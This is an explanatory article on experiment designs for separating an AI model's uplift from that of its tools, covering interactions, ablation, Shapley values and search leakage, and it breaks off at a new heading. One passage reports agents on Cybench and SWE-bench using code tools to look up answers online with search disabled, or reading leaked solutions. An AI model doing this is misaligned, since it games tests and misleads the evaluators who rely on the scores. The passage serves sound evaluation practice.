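# Factorial and ablation designs for separating one AI model's contribution from its tools

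## What an uplift figure measures when the model comes with tools

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Most are randomised trials. Researchers randomly split participants into groups called arms, give one arm the model and withhold it from another, set both the same tasks and compare the scores. Uplift is the score of the arm with the model minus that of a stated comparison arm. If 50% of the people with the model complete a task and 30% of those without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers can calculate uplift the same way for software agents, where each arm is a batch of runs without human participants.

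Companies and governments use uplift studies when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials with at least two arms, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tried in some way to gauge what an attacker could do with the model. The median study had 110 participants.

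*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing uses of "uplift". The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute means help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between one model version and the next. The paper prefers the neutral "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies an improvement, while a valid trial can find no effect or a negative one. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) did not raise completion of the main sequence of tasks, though few participants in either arm completed it.

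An uplift figure also depends on the comparison arm, which readers tend to forget once they have a number. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a control condition is "always relative to something": programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a study of the assistant measures its advantage over autocomplete.

### The bundle problem

Models usually come with tools. A typical setup has four components, meaning parts that a researcher can switch on or off: the tested model, whose contribution the study is meant to measure; web search; code execution, which lets a person or a model run programs; and one or more outside models, meaning any other AI available in the setup. When a model works as an agent, there is also a scaffold, the software that runs it in a loop. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and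 colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold as software that formats the prompts, routes the model's requests to tools, adds the results to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Parts of a scaffold can also count as components.

M stands for the tested model, S for search, C for code execution and O for outside models. For any set A of these components, v(A) is the average score when everything in A is on and everything else is off. For example, v({S}) is the average score with search alone, and v(∅) is the average score with all four components off. Each component can be on or off, so a study could in principle collect 16 scores, one for each possible set.

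A two-arm trial collects two of them. Suppose one arm gets everything and the other gets the internet only. The uplift is then

v({M, S, C, O}) − v({S}),

and three components have changed at once. Say the arms score 60% and 30%. Perhaps people with search, code execution and the outside models would have reached 60% without the tested model, in which case it added nothing. Perhaps they would have stayed at 30%, and it added all 30 points. The trial produces the same figure either way, because nobody observed v({S, C, O}). Recruiting more participants would only make the 30 more precise.

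Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because a course of therapy is also a package. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, point out that nobody knows which components made the difference when a trial finds one package better than another. A component may still have helped even if the trial finds no difference. For AI trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a treatment arm that receives both AI and dedicated training, and recommends that conditions be identical except for access to the AI.

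Published trials often bundle models with tools on purpose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a choice of models from three companies along with an AI research tool that searches the web, and compared them with novices who had the internet and no LLMs. This design suits the question of what novices can do with the AI available to them, but it was not intended to measure how much a particular model contributed and cannot do so.

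An "internet only" control arm also needs deliberate setup, because search engines now include AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some developers define the control arm by "2023 level online resources" or similar terms to exclude AI. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits its AI summaries. Without such a step, the value recorded as v({S}) moves closer to v({S, O}), and the measured uplift changes even though the tested model has not.

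### One table, two answers

The arithmetic is simplest with two components. In a hypothetical experiment, participants attempt a task with or without the tested model and with or without search. The table gives the percentage who succeed in each of the four combinations, called cells.

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| **Model off** | 10% | 30% |
| **Model on** | 40% | 50% |

The model and search together add 50 − 10 = 40 points. The model adds 40 − 10 = 30 points for someone without search and 50 − 30 = 20 points for someone who already has it. Both figures can correctly be called "the model's contribution", so the phrase is ambiguous even without measurement error.

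Each of these numbers is a simple effect, meaning the effect of switching one component on while the others stay at one stated setting. Search has two simple effects, 20 points without the model and 10 with it. A trial that compared both components with search alone would find the model's 20-point simple effect, since only the model differs between the arms. If the researchers had given the control arm neither component, they would have found a 40-point difference. Reporting those 40 points as the model's uplift for people with internet access would double the correct figure.

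The stated setting is easy to lose sight of in real studies. Watkins and Newbold discuss a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, which compared the full treatment with two stripped-down versions in arms of about 50 patients each. The three did about equally well, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation, the element all three shared, was enough by itself. But because no arm omitted behavioural activation, the trial could estimate only what the other elements added to it, not what it contributed itself.

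A main effect is the average of a component's simple effects over all settings of the others. For the model this is (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022), a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health programmes, defines it equivalently as the mean outcome across all cells where the component is on, minus the mean across all cells where it is off. This gives 45 − 20 = 25 for the model and 40 − 25 = 15 for search. The two main effects add up to the bundle's 40 points. This is always true with two components, but may not be with three or more.

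People without search gained 30 from the model and people with search gained 20, so the average of 25 describes neither group. The average also weights the two groups equally, which suits a balanced experiment, but the groups may not be equal in size outside it. If nine people in ten have search, the average gain from the model is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21.

What separates the two simple effects is the interaction, the amount by which a component's effect changes when another component comes on. The model adds 20 points with search and 30 without, so the interaction is 20 − 30 = −10. Starting from search gives the same answer, 10 − 20 = −10. Written out in cells it is

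v({M, S}) − v({S}) − v({M}) + v(∅) = 50 − 30 − 40 + 10 = −10.

Epidemiologists use the same formula. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) calls a result above zero super-additive and one below zero sub-additive. Components with a negative interaction are substitutes, in that each can provide part of what the other provides. A plausible explanation for the result in the table is that the model supplies facts that participants could also have found on the web.

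Complements have a positive interaction, meaning that together they achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer example, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had exposure to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both, so the interaction is about +3 percentage points. Code execution could behave like this in an uplift study. Participants who cannot program might score 10% with or without code execution, 40% with the model alone and 60% with both, because the model can then write programs for them to run. The interaction is 60 − 10 − 40 + 10 = +20, and the model's contribution is 30 points without code execution and 50 with it. The 20 extra points exist only when both components are present, so no amount of extra data would let us assign them to one or the other.

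A component's simple effects are equal only when the interaction is zero. In that case, "the model's contribution" has a single value, regardless of the tool setting.

These calculations use percentage points, but researchers may instead report a ratio, as Zhang and colleagues do when they find novices with LLMs 4.16 times as accurate as those without. An interaction can be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In the lung cancer data, smoking and asbestos together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, but their joint risk ratio is 0.78 times the product of their separate ratios. VanderWeele and Knol treat differences as the more relevant scale for public health because differences show how many additional people an intervention would affect. The same argument applies to misuse, where the concern is how many more people could succeed.

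Researchers work with such scores in three main ways. An ablation removes one component from the full setup and records the drop, which is 50 − 30 = 20 for the model in the first table. A factorial design tests every combination of components, or a planned fraction of them, to estimate main effects and interactions. A credit-sharing rule takes the scores as given and splits the bundle's gain among the components by a fixed formula. The Shapley value is the best-known example of such a rule.

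### Why the comparison matters for release

Suppose a company restricts any model that adds 25 points or more to a novice's success at some dangerous task. In the first table, the model adds more than 25 points for people without search and fewer than 25 for people with search, and its main effect is exactly 25. Whether the company restricts the model therefore depends on which of these figures its rule uses.

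Some published policies do name one. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward creating a known threat. The assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline is roughly v({S}), with search on and today's outside models off. A trial whose control arm could use current chatbots would instead measure v({M, S, O}) − v({S, O}), and might find almost no uplift even for a model far ahead of anything people had in 2021. Giving outside models only to the treatment arm causes the opposite error, because it credits the tested model with their contribution. Either error could lead to a wrong deployment decision, since OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining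 risk is too high unless it adds sufficient safeguards.

Other thresholds apply to the model and its tools together. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. It concluded that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The score with tools on is the right evidence for such a claim, and subtracting the tools' share would understate the danger. The wording of such thresholds may well change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026.

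Attribution matters again when a company has to choose what to restrict. Withholding the tested model takes users from v({M, S, C, O}) to v({S, C, O}), which may be a small drop if an outside model can do the same work. Releasing the model without code execution takes them to v({M, S, O}), provided they cannot run the code elsewhere. A trial that compares the full set with the internet alone measures neither v({S, C, O}) nor v({M, S, O}).

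## What it means to switch a component off

In the score v(A), every component outside A is off, but "off" can mean several things. To switch off the tested model, researchers can give participants nothing in its place or give them last year's model, and the uplift will probably differ between the two.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, add the missing information to the notation. They study teams of AI agents, each with its own role, and write the score as v_b(A), where b lists what stands in for each agent outside A. The stand-in may be nothing, which they call ablation, or another model in the same role, which they call model replacement. The notation works equally well for search or code execution. The contribution of a component i, added to a set A, is

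v_b(A ∪ {i}) − v_b(A),

and it has no definite value until the researcher has chosen b.

### Removing or replacing the tested model

Suppose, as in the earlier table, that 50% of participants succeed with search and the tested model, and 30% succeed with search alone. The other two scores below are also hypothetical.

| What the comparison arm has | Success in that arm | Uplift from the tested model |
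|---|---|---|
| Search and no model | 30% | 20 points |
| Search and the tested model's predecessor | 44% | 6 points |
| Search and the best freely available model | 47% | 3 points |

Removing the model shows how much people gain from having it rather than no AI. A threshold like OpenAI's, which uses tools from 2021 as its baseline, calls for this measurement. Comparing the model with its predecessor shows what the new version adds, which helps a company decide whether its last safety assessment still holds. Comparing it with the best free model shows what a release would add to the abilities people already have.

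Comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide a slow build-up. If each of five successive versions adds 6 points, no single release looks alarming, yet the last version is 30 points above where the series began. Uplift over the best free model shrinks whenever another company releases a better free one, even though the tested model has not changed. Anyone reporting that uplift needs to name the free model and give the date.

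In an autonomous agent, switching the model off is informative only if something replaces it. Search and code execution do nothing until a model calls them, so v({S, C}), the score with those tools alone, is zero on almost any task. If the agent scores 60%, removing the model gives a contribution of 60 points, which is just the agent's score. In a human trial, v({S, C}) is worth measuring because a person can search the web and write programs without a model.

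Lu and colleagues tested how much the choice between removal and replacement matters. They built teams of four or five worker agents for three benchmarks, PlanCraft (crafting tasks modelled on the game Minecraft), WorkBench (office work such as email and scheduling) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents). Two of their four team layouts also had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and directed the others. The researchers switched agents off in two separate ways, by removing the agent (ablation) and by giving its role to an open-source model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They used 50 tasks from each benchmark and ran every configuration three times.

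On PlanCraft, the orchestrator had by far the largest contribution under ablation, 0.23 in one layout and 0.31 in the other, while the workers scored between 0.02 and 0.11. Under replacement, the same orchestrator usually ranked at the bottom or had a negative contribution. Both results can hold because the teams depended on having a coordinator, but the Qwen model could coordinate about as well as the original or better. Ablation measures the combined contribution of the role and the model, while replacement measures how much better the model does than a particular substitute. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two methods define different attribution problems, so neither approximates the other. An evaluator who wants to know what the tested model contributes to an agent needs to use replacement.

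Replacing the model with a weaker one shows how much the original's extra ability contributes in that role, and replacing it with a stronger one shows what effect an upgrade would have.

Researchers have also tried to save money by asking a language model judge to read the agents' conversation and estimate how the team would have done without one of its members. Lu and colleagues compared such estimates with real ablations on PlanCraft, using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and negative when the estimates are worse than guessing the average every time. The best judge reached 0.42 when the agents worked independently, but every judge had a negative R² when the team had an orchestrator, so these estimates can't yet replace running the team without the agent.

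Replacement can also improve a system. By swapping the models behind low-contribution agents, Lu and colleagues raised task performance by up to 17% and cut costs by up to 35% across three benchmarks. They counted only the cost of tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) from closed commercial models, and treated the open-source substitutes as free. On PlanCraft, replacing the lowest-ranked agent's model raised success by 9% where workers operated independently and by 11% where they talked as peers. Removing the lowest-ranked agent lowered success in both layouts with an orchestrator. On WorkBench, however, one team with an orchestrator improved from 39% to 55% after losing its lowest-ranked member.

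In a further test on MetaGPT, a system that organises agents like a software company, the researchers replaced the model behind three roles, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from 62% to 79%. The original model was GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, and the substitute was Qwen3 Coder 30B, a newer model specialised in code. The simplest explanation is that the substitute was better at the work, so gains like these do not show that the replaced roles were unimportant. A negative contribution measured by replacement depends on both the original model and the substitute, and could turn positive with a weaker substitute.

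### Switching off search, code execution and outside models

Researchers can block search entirely, filter out certain sites or dates, or leave the tool running and remove useful documents from what it searches. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options using Perplexity's search agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, one agent scored about three times as high with unrestricted search as with none. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, caused only a modest drop. Limiting search to pages from before the benchmark's release gave scores between those for no search and unrestricted search, although the filter can miss pages that lack a recorded date.

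Removing a tool is also different from removing the information it provides. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment with six models on difficult web-research questions, in which a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right. The models answered 26.1% on average with no tools, but only 6.2% when they could search and every document supporting the correct answer had been deleted. Search without those documents was worse than no search, apparently because irrelevant results drew the models away from correct guesses. The measured contribution of working search is therefore 19.9 points larger if "off" means deleting the supporting documents rather than removing the tool.

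The right way to switch a component off depends on the decision being made. A company considering a release without search needs the no-tool condition. Someone asking what would happen if websites took down hazardous pages needs the condition with documents deleted.

With a frozen snapshot, search stays on, but every arm searches the same fixed collection of pages. Live search results can change during a study, and a snapshot removes that variation. BrowseComp-Plus uses a snapshot of 100,195 documents. However, a study that uses a snapshot measures the value of searching that collection, which may lack pages that a real user would find.

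An agent that can run code can also use it to search the web if it has an internet connection, even when its search tool is switched off. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, searched its evaluation logs in 2025 and found agents using command-line and Python tools to look up solutions online. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and OpenAI's o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, CAISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could install packages. In two cases, o3 used it to read a newer version of the code that already contained the bug fix. A study could record such a run as "search off, code on" when the agent had both. To keep search off, researchers need to install the necessary packages beforehand and then cut the connection.

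Code execution can also be partly on. In a coding setup used by Lu and colleagues, one agent can run the current program against a problem's public examples, but no agent has a general-purpose command line. Switching on that limited tool may have a much smaller effect than switching on full code execution, so a report should state what the agent could run.

Researchers can remove outside models one at a time or all at once. If participants have two similar chatbots besides the tested model, removing either one may not change the score because participants can still use the other, while removing both lowers it. A result for "outside models off" should therefore list the models removed. Some may remain available by accident, since search pages can include AI summaries and a program with internet access can send requests to a model. An outside model may also have its own role, such as checking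 code before submission, in which case removing the model also removes the check, whereas replacing it keeps the check in place.

### What else changes with the switch

Removing a search tool means changing the prompt that describes it, and other instructions may change too. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested agents with five optional parts, including tool use. The text that described the search tool also told the model how to submit its final answer. On a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1, a small Llama model scored between 0 and 0.099 without that text and between 0.142 and 0.284 with it. Liu acknowledges that the missing submission instructions explain part of the gap. The remedy is to put everything the agent always needs into a fixed base prompt and edit only the block that lists the tools, as *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang,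 Gallardo et al., 2026) did.

Even a clean edit tests only one wording of the prompt. Liu wrote the prompts in three equivalent ways and found that the ranking of six configurations changed between versions, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. The order of the blocks within the prompt also mattered. An agent with tools alone still beat one with all five parts in all three versions. Running each cell with several wordings and averaging the scores makes a study less dependent on one prompt.

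Tools also lengthen the context, the text a model processes at each step, because their descriptions and results are added to it, and a longer context can hurt performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. To control for length, researchers can replace the missing component with meaningless text of the same length, as Liu did, but this does not reproduce the distraction of plausible but irrelevant search results. Searching a collection that lacks the supporting documents comes closer, but the results can themselves harm performance, as the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% showed.

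Each search uses a step and some tokens. Under a fixed limit, an agent without search can use them for something else, while an agent with more tools may run out before it finishes, so the choice of limit can decide the result. When Zhang and colleagues had agents translate mathematics into the Lean programming language, the full agent kept making significant gains until about step 14. Stopping it at step 8 would have understated what its tools could do.

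Removing a worker from a team also reduces the team's total budget. If five workers can each take three steps in each of five rounds, the team has 75 steps. Removing one worker leaves 60, unless the researchers divide the other 15 among the remaining workers. With fewer steps, the team may score lower simply because it did less work. Replacing the worker avoids this problem because the replacement gets the same number of steps.

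Researchers usually address this by giving every cell an equal budget, but they have to decide whether to equalise steps or tokens. Steps that return long search results use more tokens, so cells with equal steps can differ widely in tokens. Reporting scores under both limits shows whether the choice matters. The scaffold's rules for retrying after an error and for stopping also affect the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should either hold the scaffold fixed or vary it as a factor.

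A time limit can favour one model for reasons unrelated to ability. Lu and colleagues allowed 600 seconds for each task. Under such a limit, a substitute model on a slow server completes fewer steps, so the tested model looks better partly because its server is faster. For agents, limiting steps or tokens instead avoids this problem. In human trials, every arm should have the same total time. Participants with a fast assistant may finish early and use the remaining minutes to check their work. This is a benefit of the model, so researchers should record it rather than correct for it. Researchers also need to check that participants used only the tools assigned to their arm.

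### Test answers that leak through search

An agent with search may find the test's answers online. Many benchmarks are public, and their questions and answers are copied on dataset sites, exam-preparation pages and forums. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of Humanity's Last Exam, including the answers, for about 3% of its questions. When the researchers blocked the site and reran those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. That is roughly half a percentage point over the whole benchmark, a small part of what search added, but this estimate covers only one website.

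In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks across the web, using six medical benchmarks and mainly one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time when a leak appeared and 79% one turn later. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted turns with no provisional answer as wrong.

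Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised overall scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on questions where its search results contained no sign of the benchmark. That comparison assumes both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, the same comparison gives the opposite result, with 91.3% overall and 92.8% on the questions without such signs. Rerunning the same questions with the source blocked, as Han and colleagues did, gives better evidence because the difficulty stays the same.

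A high leakage rate can leave a score almost unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaks could have added very little. Leaks matter more on hard tests, where a model has few other ways to reach the answer.

Leaks distort attribution because they occur mainly in cells where search is on, or where code can reach the internet, so whatever they add to the score is counted as a contribution of search. They can also create a false interaction, because some models are better at finding leaked answers. CAISI caught only GPT-5 and o3 retrieving Cybench solutions, and both were among the more capable models it examined. If a new model finds leaked answers that its predecessor misses, the model and search will look like complements even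 if the new model is no better at the task itself.

Blocklists help, but they stop only the sites on the list. Restricting search to trusted sources can also fail. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, leaked no answers in the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles. A frozen snapshot is safer if researchers first check it for the test questions. Even without internet access, an agent may find answers in its own files. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

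Another approach is to write new questions. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction, and every model tested on it scored below 2% without tools. Using recent facts keeps models from getting credit for search skill when they answer from memory, and new questions have had little time to spread online. This protection weakens as models train on later data and copies of the questions circulate. Keeping a test set private protects it for longer, but outsiders then cannot check the questions.

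Researchers should also read the logs, as CAISI recommends. Its staff used a language model to search for cheating and then confirmed each reported success by hand, but they warn that the tool may have missed some cases. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' automatic check for leaked answers caught 83.3% of the cases that human reviewers identified. Such checks are harder with commercial agents that return only a summary and a list of links. When a log reveals a leak, deleting only the affected run would leave the cells with different sets of questions. To keep the cells comparable, researchers can either drop the question from every cell or block the source in every cell and run the question again.

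## Removing one component at a time

A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full setup. Researchers score it, remove one component, score what is left, put the component back and go on to the next. If N is the full set of components, the contribution of component i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

Removing one component at a time from a system with n components takes n + 1 configurations, one for the full setup and one for each removal. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With four components (the tested model, search, code execution and outside models), that means 5 configurations instead of 16. With ten, it means 11 instead of 1,024.

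Every drop is measured from the same full-setup score, so an error in that score affects all of them. If by chance the full setup scores 5 points too high, every component looks 5 points more useful than it is.

The reverse procedure, add-one-in, starts from a bare setup and adds each component separately. It measures the effect of component i as v({i}) − v(∅) and also takes n + 1 configurations. For agents, the bare setup usually has to include a model in a minimal scaffold, since tools alone score zero.

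Both procedures measure simple effects, leave-one-out with all the other components on and add-one-in with all the others off. In the earlier table, where the four cells were 10%, 30%, 40% and 50%, leave-one-out gives 20 points for the model and 10 for search, while add-one-in gives 30 and 20. The two procedures disagree because the components interact. The leave-one-out effects total 30 points and the add-one-in effects total 50, but the bundle gained 40.

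If a system has two or three components, removing each one from the full system and adding each one to a baseline with none covers every combination. With four components, these two procedures cover 10 of the 16 combinations and miss the six that contain exactly two components.

### Substitutes and complements at the extremes

The disagreement is largest when a model and a tool are perfect substitutes or perfect complements. In both hypothetical cases, the model and tool together raise the score from 0 to 60.

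| | Neither | Model only | Tool only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Add-one-in, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Complements** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A model and a search engine might be substitutes because both supply the same missing fact. Removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each a contribution of 0, but removing both lowers the score by 60 points. The contribution of 0 is the right figure for a company deciding whether to withhold the model from people who will keep the search engine. It doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the model raises the score of someone without the search engine from 0 to 60.

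A model that writes programs and a tool that runs them might be complements, adding 60 points together but nothing separately. Leave-one-out then gives each a contribution of 60, for a total of 120, twice the actual gain. Each figure correctly describes the loss from removing that component, but adding them counts the same 60 points twice.

Removing components in pairs would reveal two components that substitute for each other, but not three. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of three agents with identical answers, any one of which is enough for the full score of 14. Removing one or two of the agents leaves the score unchanged. Researchers therefore have to remove all the overlapping components at once, which requires knowing beforehand which ones overlap.

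### Removing components in sequence

In a sequential ablation, researchers remove a component, leave it out, and then remove the next. The drops in score always add up to the bundle's total gain, because each drop starts from the score where the previous one ended. How the total divides among the components depends on the order in which they are removed.

In the earlier table, removing the model first lowers the score from 50 to 30, and then removing search lowers it to 10, so each is credited with 20 points. Removing search first lowers the score from 50 to 40, and then removing the model lowers it to 10, so search is credited with 10 points and the model with 30. With perfect substitutes, the component removed second is credited with all 60 points, while with perfect complements the component removed first is. Four components can be removed in 24 different orders.

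The same problem affects tables that build a system up, with one row for the model, another for "+ search" and a third for "+ code execution". The third row shows the gain from adding code execution to a model that already has search, and that gain might be quite different if the two tools were added in the opposite order. A single sequence is informative when the order has a practical reason, such as a company planning to withdraw code execution first, and search only if that proves insufficient.

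### Three mechanisms in MH-Lab

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) used leave-one-out on parts of a scaffold in *MedicalHarness*. Besides comparing whole scaffolds, they built MH-Lab, a simple scaffold with a fixed loop and three mechanisms that they could switch off separately. Context management has the model summarise older parts of its history as the context fills up. Planning gives the model a tool for writing a plan, which the scaffold displays at every turn. Direct tool exposure lists all the task tools and lets the model call them by name. When direct tool exposure is off, the model must find the tools with a search function and call them through a special command.

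The researchers tested two open-weight models on 107 medical tasks in four environments: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, workflows on clinical data, and browser tasks such as resolving an insurance denial. They scheduled three runs of each task with each model in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,568 runs. Testing all eight combinations of the mechanisms would have taken 5,136 runs.

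The effects were largest in the browser tasks. The table shows the share of these tasks completed with the full scaffold and how that share changed when one mechanism was turned off.

| Model | Full scaffold | Context management off | Planning off | Tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 0.44 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

Removing context management lowered Qwen's success rate by 0.39 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.57) and GPT-OSS's by 0.17 (0.07 to 0.28). Both models lost roughly nine-tenths of their successes, and Qwen's drop is larger mainly because its success rate was higher to begin with. According to the logs, the losses occurred because the accumulated history, without summaries, exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65, and those runs ended early.

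GPT-OSS's three drops add up to 0.50, although its full score was only 0.18. Since a score can't fall below zero, the three mechanisms together can't have contributed more than 0.18. This is a real example of the complements case, as GPT-OSS apparently needed all three mechanisms to finish a browser task, so removing any one removed nearly all its successes. For Qwen, only context management made a clear difference.

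A score near zero can also hide a component's effect. On the clinical data workflows, removing context management lowered Qwen's success rate by only 0.04, but Qwen rarely completed these tasks even with the full scaffold. On the tasks with a reference list of correct items, the share of those items that Qwen found fell by 0.29. Removing planning barely changed Qwen's score on clinical calculations either, but the number of runs without a valid submission rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

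#### Mechanisms that rarely operate

Removing a component can affect the results only if the component operates during the test. When Wang and colleagues ran ready-made scaffolds with the models' normal context limits, summarisation started in only 2–5% of runs. The other runs would have ended the same way without it, apart from random variation. If a component operates in a share p of runs, removing it can therefore change the success rate by at most p.

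An effect this small is hard to detect. With m pairs of runs, the expected test statistic is at most √(m × p/(1 − p)), even if every use of the mechanism decided whether the run succeeded. The study had 69 to 96 pairs per environment, so this maximum was between 1.19 and 2.25, compared with the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The researchers therefore lowered MH-Lab's input limit to 65,536 tokens so that summarisation would start more often. The drops of 0.39 and 0.17 were measured at that lower limit, and the effect could be much smaller with the normal limits.

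Three of the ready-made scaffolds offered the model "skill" tools in every run, but no model called one in its 321 runs per scaffold. An ablation of those tools would have shown no effect, but that result would not measure their value on tasks that need them. The same problem arises in an uplift study whose participants have code execution but no reason to use it. Researchers should therefore count how often each component was used before interpreting a finding of no effect.

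Removing a component can also have no measured effect because the scaffold has a backup. With a limit of about 80,000 tokens, switching off summarisation lowered Qwen's score on the patient-history questions from 0.62 to 0.44 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. In another scaffold, Hermes, the score stayed at 0.83, though that comparison had only 23 pairs of runs. OpenClaw stops with an error when the history is too long, whereas Hermes trims the history and continues. Trimming and summarising are substitutes, so removing one of them from Hermes may have little effect on the score.

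### Leave-one-out as a cheap proxy

Despite these problems, leave-one-out often identifies the same important components as methods that test every combination. Lu and colleagues tested teams of four to six agents and compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding a component over every possible order of adding the components. The two methods' rankings had an average correlation between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the researchers altered the agents.

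They also checked whether the differences in ranking mattered in practice. Following each ranking, they altered one agent, then two, and so on, and averaged the team's success over the sequence. On average, the leave-one-out rankings scored only 0.004 lower than the Shapley rankings, against a typical score of 0.38.

Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. The reduction was 2.2 to 3.3 times when the researchers removed agents, because many of the extra combinations are small teams that use few tokens. It was larger when they replaced agents' models, because every team then stays at full size. *Agent That Matters* reports a similar result for MetaGPT, the simulated software company. On two sets of programming tasks, leave-one-out was a reliable proxy for the Shapley value. The Product Manager was essential, while the QA Engineer added little or lowered the score.

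Part of this agreement comes from one agent that the team can't do without. Lu and colleagues studied a coding team in which only the Coder could edit the solution, so every team without it scored zero. Almost any method would rank the Coder first. When they recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

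Leave-one-out agreed much less with the Shapley ranking when a team had duplicate agents. The team for office tasks included two agents with the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing when the first was present. Leave-one-out estimated contributions near zero for most of the team's agents, and its correlation with the Shapley ranking was 0.10 to 0.50 in the affected layouts.

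Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of duplication. Three agents answered separate parts of 50 medical questions, and the researchers scored every combination of their answers to obtain exact Shapley values. Even without duplicates, leave-one-out had a rank correlation of only 0.575 with those values. (They used Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower numbers than the one Lu and colleagues used.) With an identical copy of each agent, the correlation fell to zero, because the copy still supplied the same answer when an agent was removed. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the failure with duplicates follows from the arithmetic rather than from their data.

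These comparisons are mostly about rankings, but a release threshold depends on amounts. In the complements case, leave-one-out correctly ranks the model and the tool as equal but credits them with a combined 120 points. That is acceptable for a developer looking for the weakest part of an agent, but not for an evaluator who has to report how many points the tested model added.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, worked out the formal relationship while studying ways to explain language models' predictions. Among all the possible orders of adding n components, component i comes last in a fraction 1/n of them, and its gain in those orders is its leave-one-out value. So

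Shapley value of i = (1/n) × leave-one-out value of i + the part from orders where i comes earlier.

This average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 60 = 30 in the substitutes case and ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 in the complements case. Leave-one-out uses only the orders where the component comes last, so it gives 0 for substitutes and 60 for complements.

Leave-one-out values equal Shapley values when components don't interact. If the model always adds 20 points and search always adds 10, whatever else is on, both methods give 20 and 10. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conclusion that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values if the component adds anything when added earlier is therefore too strong as stated. With two components, the methods agree only when there is no interaction, and with more, they can differ whenever some components interact.

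### Drift in long agent runs

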